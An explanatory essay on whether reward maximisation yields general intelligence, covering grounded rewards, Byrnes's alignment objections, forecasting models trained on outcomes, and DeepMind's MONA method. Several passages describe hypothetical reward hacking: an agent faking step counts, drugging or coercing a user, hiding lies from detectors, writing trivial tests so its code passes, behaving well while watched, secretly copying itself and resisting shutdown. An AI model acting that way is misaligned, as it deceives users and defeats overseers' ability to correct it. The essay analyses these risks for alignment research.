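In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent maximising even a simple reward would have to become intelligent if its environment were complex enough. One example is a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To do well, it has to recognise good nuts, collect them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. It gets no separate reward for sight, memory or social skill. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would likewise need language to predict messes from conversation, and enough social intelligence to persuade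 children to make less mess.

Go is a precedent for learning many skills from one reward. Researchers once studied openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own measure of success, and found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these skills from a reward for winning.

The hypothesis implies that many different rewards would produce much the same general intelligence. This is a stronger claim than the easily accepted one that a reward designed for one ability can produce that ability. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would also need to see, move and remember. If this is right, developers do not need a formula for intelligence or an average over benchmarks, because an agent could develop general intelligence by learning to achieve almost any demanding goal in its environment.

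That would solve only part of the specification problem, because developers would still have to choose which outcomes to reward. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, imagines training AlphaZero on the board game Reversi with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The system becomes superhuman at winning, or at losing if its developers swap the two signs. Both versions would have to learn to look ahead and judge positions, so the choice of reward hardly affects the system's ability but entirely determines what it does with that ability.

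### Objections to the hypothesis

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that its supporters offer no specific evidence. The squirrel example is weak evidence because, as the work on inferring goals found, any behaviour is consistent with some reward. Describing a squirrel as a reward maximiser therefore does not show that maximising a reward made it clever. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, also denies that reward maximisation explains abilities such as language, perception and imitation. A real test would be to train an agent on one simple reward in a rich environment and see which other abilities appear. Go was such a test, but its environment was very limited.

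In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number as the reward. They accept that a single number is enough for learning and imitation, but argue that most decisions outside games involve conflicting aims. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. Plan A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, plan B scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and plan C scores 4 on both. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the plans earn 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either plan A or plan B always earns at least 5, so no choice of weights selects plan C. Yet an owner who cannot tolerate a very low score on either aim would choose plan C.

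This is a problem for weighted sums more than for single-number rewards. A reward equal to the smaller of the two totals, given at the end of the day, is still a single number and would select plan C. Vamplew and colleagues also describe someone who puts one aim strictly first and uses the other only to break ties. No single number can represent that preference if both aims vary continuously. But if the first aim is safety, scored in whole points, and the second is speed, scored in whole points from 0 to 99, then 100 times safety plus speed represents it exactly.

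Their argument about changing goals is harder to answer. An agent that receives only a total score cannot tell how much came from speed and how much from safety, so it has to learn again when its owner's priorities change. If it receives the two scores separately, it can learn about both and adjust as soon as the priorities change. Animals seem to work this way. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it has given animals separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain. Even for salt alone, the body has taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors in the blood.

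Someone also has to find an environment that demands every ability. McGill University's *Reward is Enough* slides suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, which reflects the environment's role. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) lists open questions about the hypothesis, including which learning algorithm to use and what the reward function should look like.

Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, asks what environment would reward one human ability, designing reinforcement-learning agents. Rewarding each new agent would encourage the system to produce many simple ones. Rewarding good agents requires a measure of how good an agent is, which is the problem that universal intelligence was supposed to solve. Rewarding some other task that seems to require agent design may also fail, because the system could find a way to do the task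 without designing agents. Proving the hypothesis one ability at a time also leads to a regress. If agents can learn chess, they should be able to learn to design agents that learn chess, then agents that design such agents, and so on.

AI agents have since designed successful training methods, as in Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers. But people had already written the benchmarks that scored those methods, so the result is consistent with Alexander's point.

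Some behaviour may be impossible to learn from reward in practice, even if the right reward exists. Silver and colleagues concede that a newborn gazelle must know how to flee from a lion before it has any chance to learn. An agent also can't learn from a reward it never receives. If a reward comes only after 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, an agent choosing at random will need about 10²⁰ attempts. An untrained agent rewarded only for the profits of a company it founds is much less likely still to reach its reward by chance.

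Readers of Byrnes's posts disagree about how serious this is. One estimates that evolution used at least 10⁴² arithmetic operations to make people good learners, far more than any computer could perform. Byrnes answers that the better comparison is one person's lifetime, in which a brain learns from rewards with modest computation. He adds that people learn to drive with minimal instruction, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and about $5 billion. Other readers reply that a learner driver already has years of experience of the world, a brain shaped by evolution, and roads redesigned for human drivers over a century. Imitation training gives language models a similar head start, so a practical version of the hypothesis would probably begin with human data.

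### Letting the world give the score

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton say that agents like AlphaZero never moved from games to open-ended work because games have one precisely defined reward, whereas reality has many that seem ill-defined. Language models learned to do open-ended work by imitating people, but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They propose restoring that ability with agents that act in the world for months or years and learn from what happens. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a lecture in which Sutton illustrated this kind of learning with a video of a baby crawling and examining his toys.

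In support, Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making predictions and seeing them fail. A system that only studies existing opinions cannot find out in this way that those opinions are wrong.

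Dozens of signals could serve as rewards, including crop yields, energy consumption, exam results, profits and error rates. An agent looking for a stronger material could earn reward based on the measured tensile strength of the materials it finds. People can also provide grounded rewards by reporting consequences they have experienced, such as whether a cake tasted good when they ate it. An expert who only reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will taste good is giving an opinion in advance.

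No one signal suits every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a second network to produce the reward. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. In effect, it determines which signals count for the user's goal and how to combine them. The agent learns to maximise the combined signal, while occasional feedback from the user adjusts the combination.

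In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness. Suppose the network starts by giving one point for every 1,000 steps a day, one for each hour of sleep, and one for each beat per minute that her resting heart rate has dropped. The assistant tries some plans, and after a few weeks the user complains that she is exhausted. The network then raises the reward for sleep to four points an hour.

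| Plan | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Fall in heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her old habits | 5,000 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 33 |
| Late-night runs | 14,000 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 36 |
| Walks and early nights | 9,000 | 8 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

Late-night runs earn the most reward at first, but walks and early nights earn the most after the correction. One complaint from the user changes the score of every plan the assistant tries afterwards, which is why Silver and Sutton expect a little human data to support a great deal of learning. The assistant could also find an odd routine that no trainer would recommend and earn reward for it if the readings improved, so a human judge's opinion of the plan doesn't limit what it can learn.

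Silver and Sutton cite systems such as AlphaProof as early signs of the change. Those systems had exact rules for success, but a fitness tracker only provides readings that usually correlate with fitness.

### Why Byrnes expects the plan to fail

Byrnes agrees that future agents will probably learn mostly from experience. What he disputes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), is that developers could steer them in this way. His argument has three steps:

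1. An agent can raise each signal without doing what the user wants. It could fasten her step counter to a paint shaker, drug her so that she sleeps, or force her to exercise and stop her from switching it off. An agent rewarded for her Spanish exam results in five years' time could bribe or threaten the examiner, or spend the intervening years gathering money in case it proved useful.
2. Choosing more cleverly among such rewards does not help. Byrnes imagines a network that sets the weights on 100 different signals. If every possible combination leads a capable agent to behave badly, it makes no difference which one the network selects.
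3. Developers cannot rely on correcting the reward later. At present they train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change something. An agent that plans well enough in the real world would treat this as one more obstacle, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. It might behave well while being watched and secretly copy itself elsewhere.

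The fitness example illustrates the second step. A paint shaker that registers 100,000 steps a day on the tracker adds 100 points under either version of the reward, more than any honest plan earns in total. The network could stop counting steps, but then it could no longer reward walking. As long as the tracker gives the same readings for shaking and walking, any formula based on those readings gives them the same reward.

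The user's feedback could distinguish them, since she knows that she has not been walking. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver similarly suggested that if a system told to make paperclips began to distress people, their distress signals would lead it to change its goal. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that feedback is also a signal, which an agent could raise by coercing people or altering them so that they show less distress.

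The first step is the best supported. It agrees with the proof that almost any useful proxy is hackable when a system can adjust its policy freely, and with the cheating that METR observed. The harm depends on what the agent can do. A fitness assistant that can only send messages can't kidnap anyone, and would likely fail by recommending whatever the tracker counts. The third step is a forecast about agents that plan far better than present ones and have much more freedom to act.

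Byrnes also assumes that such an agent will pursue whatever its reward function rewards. One reader suggests that training may instead instil a collection of desires and aversions with no coherent plan behind them, which resembles Turner's view of reward. That would make a deliberate takeover less likely, but it would not make the agent do what the user wanted.

One commenter on the post argues that companies have a commercial incentive to fix reward hacking, because they will have to solve it before they can build anything very capable, and that the solution might also help with safety.

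Byrnes thinks companies could avoid the problem with a reward button. The owner tells an agent to earn a billion dollars honestly and presses the button only after waiting to make sure the money is real. She doesn't have to understand how the agent did it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Rewards would be rare, but Byrnes expects developers to learn to train on rare rewards before they reach general intelligence. The commenter objects that waiting for people to grade results would remove most of the value of automation.

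The button is an extreme version of a grounded reward. Byrnes says it would not work for AI safety research, because the owner can see money in her account but can be convinced by a wrong argument. He says it would also stop working once the agent could seize the button. If he is right, grounded rewards could produce capable and profitable agents for some time even if nobody had solved the specification problem.

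Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and his talks from the period address such worries in general terms. In one that Byrnes quotes, he said of threatening AIs, "They don't even exist yet", and asked whether people were projecting their fear of outsiders onto them. Byrnes points out that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself discusses agents that do not yet exist. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports Sutton's view that the politicisation of AI is partly responsible for public fear of it, and that "decentralized cooperation" is more robust than imposing a common purpose. These arguments concern how society should treat AI and do not settle what reward function a fitness assistant should have.

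### Designing reward functions as a field of study

By December 2025, Byrnes was arguing that reward design as a whole lacked researchers. He writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in how AI researchers approach neuroscience. They study how the brain learns from rewards, which mainly involves the cortex and basal ganglia, and largely ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks determine what counts as rewarding.

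He illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. In practice, this is a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function can only respond to lies that something detects. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a lie, loses 10 if the lie is detected, and is caught 5 per cent of the time. Lying then earns 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average, so training encourages it. If the agent learns to hide its lies better and detection falls to 1 per cent, the average rises to 0.9. Raising the penalty to 200 would make the average negative at either rate, but the agent would still gain from avoiding detection altogether.

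Byrnes's companion post, *Reward Function Design*, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. The tracker, the exam and the button are all behaviorist, as are nearly all rewards in the research literature. Byrnes expects every such reward to lead a sufficiently capable agent to misbehave when nobody can see.

The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes believes that human brains have such rewards. A person who imagines how a friend would react to her behaviour can feel pride or shame at once, even if the friend will never know. Someone who sees a large spider and closes her eyes still feels unsafe, because believing that a spider is near is unpleasant. If only the sight of it were unpleasant, she would learn to deal with spiders by closing her eyes.

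He also considers freezing an agent's desires before it learns to exploit mistakes in the reward, which resembles stopping optimisation early. This prevents some reward hacking but leaves the agent with a rougher idea of what its designers wanted, which may mislead it in new situations. He has no solution to this trade-off.

Human social instincts are evidence that some reward function can produce both great ability and concern for others, at least sometimes. They are less useful as a design, because nobody knows in detail how they work. A reward that reads an agent's thoughts would also be a proxy. If a detector recognises lies by a certain pattern of network activity, training can favour lies that produce a different pattern. Byrnes's case for more research is sound even if one rejects his forecasts, because Silver and Sutton describe their two-level scheme in only a few paragraphs of their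 essay.

### Forecasters trained on what happened

Forecasting is the most developed test of grounded rewards for language models. The model states the probability of an event, such as a party winning an election, and the world later supplies the answer. The usual reward is based on the Brier score:

r = −(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the evidence really supports a probability of 0.7. A model that says 0.7 loses 0.21 on average. One that says 0.5 loses 0.25, and one that claims certainty loses 0.30. Under this rule a model always does best on average by stating the probability it believes, so it gains nothing from sounding confident.

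In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in this way on about 110,000 questions. About 100,000 were synthetic, and the rest came from a prediction market, where people bet on events. The events had already happened, so the researchers did not have to wait for the answers, and they gave the model only news from before each outcome.

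The researchers had to stop dividing by the spread of the rewards, as group scoring usually does. If eight forecasts of the same event all lie between 0.60 and 0.62, their rewards are almost equal, but the division turns the tiny differences into large ones. The researchers also penalised gibberish, answers in other languages and missing explanations, because checking a forecast against the outcome of an election does not reward clear explanations.

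Averaging seven forecasts per question, the model had a Brier score of 0.193. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. That was about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a much more expensive model. Its probabilities were also better calibrated than o1's, meaning that events it gave a 70 per cent chance happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. In simulated betting it made $127, against $92 for o1.

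Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated questions from news reports and had the model name an answer, such as who would be appointed to a post. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models at forecasting, and its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting. This is modest evidence that a grounded reward can teach something general, though knowing how far to trust an answer is only a small part of general capability.

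Both models had already learned from human text, and each was compared with other models. The results show that real outcomes can work as a reward despite their noise, but not that training on them makes a model better than the best human forecasters.

The noise makes learning slow. Suppose the right probability for each of many events is 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.6. The first forecaster's average loss is 0.01 lower per question, but luck moves the difference by about 0.09 on a typical question. The better forecaster's lead is twice the likely error only after about 340 independent questions. Many real questions are not independent, because one war or recession can settle hundreds of them together.

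Using past events avoids the wait only when the outcome is already known. To learn to forecast ten years ahead, a model must answer questions that someone could have asked at least ten years ago, without any knowledge of what came later. Most models were trained on text about those years, so developers would need a model trained only on older text, and it would learn about a world that has since changed.

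Somebody also has to resolve the questions. Market data and news reports answer questions about prices, elections and appointments, but no one records whether a rejected treatment would have worked better than the chosen one. An adviser most needs to get such comparisons right. A trial can supply some of them by giving different treatments to similar groups, but it can't do so for something like a ten-year employment plan.

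A forecaster that can act can also earn its reward by making its predictions come true. The models in these studies only answered questions about the past, but the kind of agent Silver and Sutton describe would be able to influence the events that determine its reward.

### Giving up plans that nobody can assess

Other DeepMind researchers, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), take the opposite approach with a method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action earns credit for the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn a long strategy because it worked, even if nobody understands why it worked. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward and a score from an overseer who judges how promising the action looks.

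In one MONA experiment, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. Suppose its programs pass thorough tests half the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training gives the first step an average return of 0.5 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer scores the tests regardless of whether the program later passes them, and might give 0.8 to thorough tests and 0.1 to trivial ones. In the experiment, ordinary training produced tests that were too easy, and MONA largely prevented this.

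MONA is meant to stop an agent from learning to prepare a trick in advance. The agent can still plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer finds convincing. MONA does not protect against a trick that fits into a single step, such as a persuasive but false answer.

MONA also loses good strategies that look bad at first. Sutton likes to cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which several expert commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo could learn to value such moves because they led to wins. A MONA agent overseen by those commentators would have received a low score for the move, and the later win would not have corrected that score. The overseers could study the game afterwards and approve similar moves in future, but the agent could then advance only as fast as its overseers learned.

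Byrnes notes that the two DeepMind groups describe strategies beyond human understanding in strikingly similar language, one as an aim and the other as a danger. He thinks both groups are right. In his view, MONA is too limiting to reach general intelligence, which probably requires long-term goals, and he considers this bad news.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company has announced that it will build agents that learn from experience, but it is not known to have published a reward function for them. As of late 2026, no grounded reward is known to have produced general ability by itself, and the most general systems are still first trained to imitate human text.
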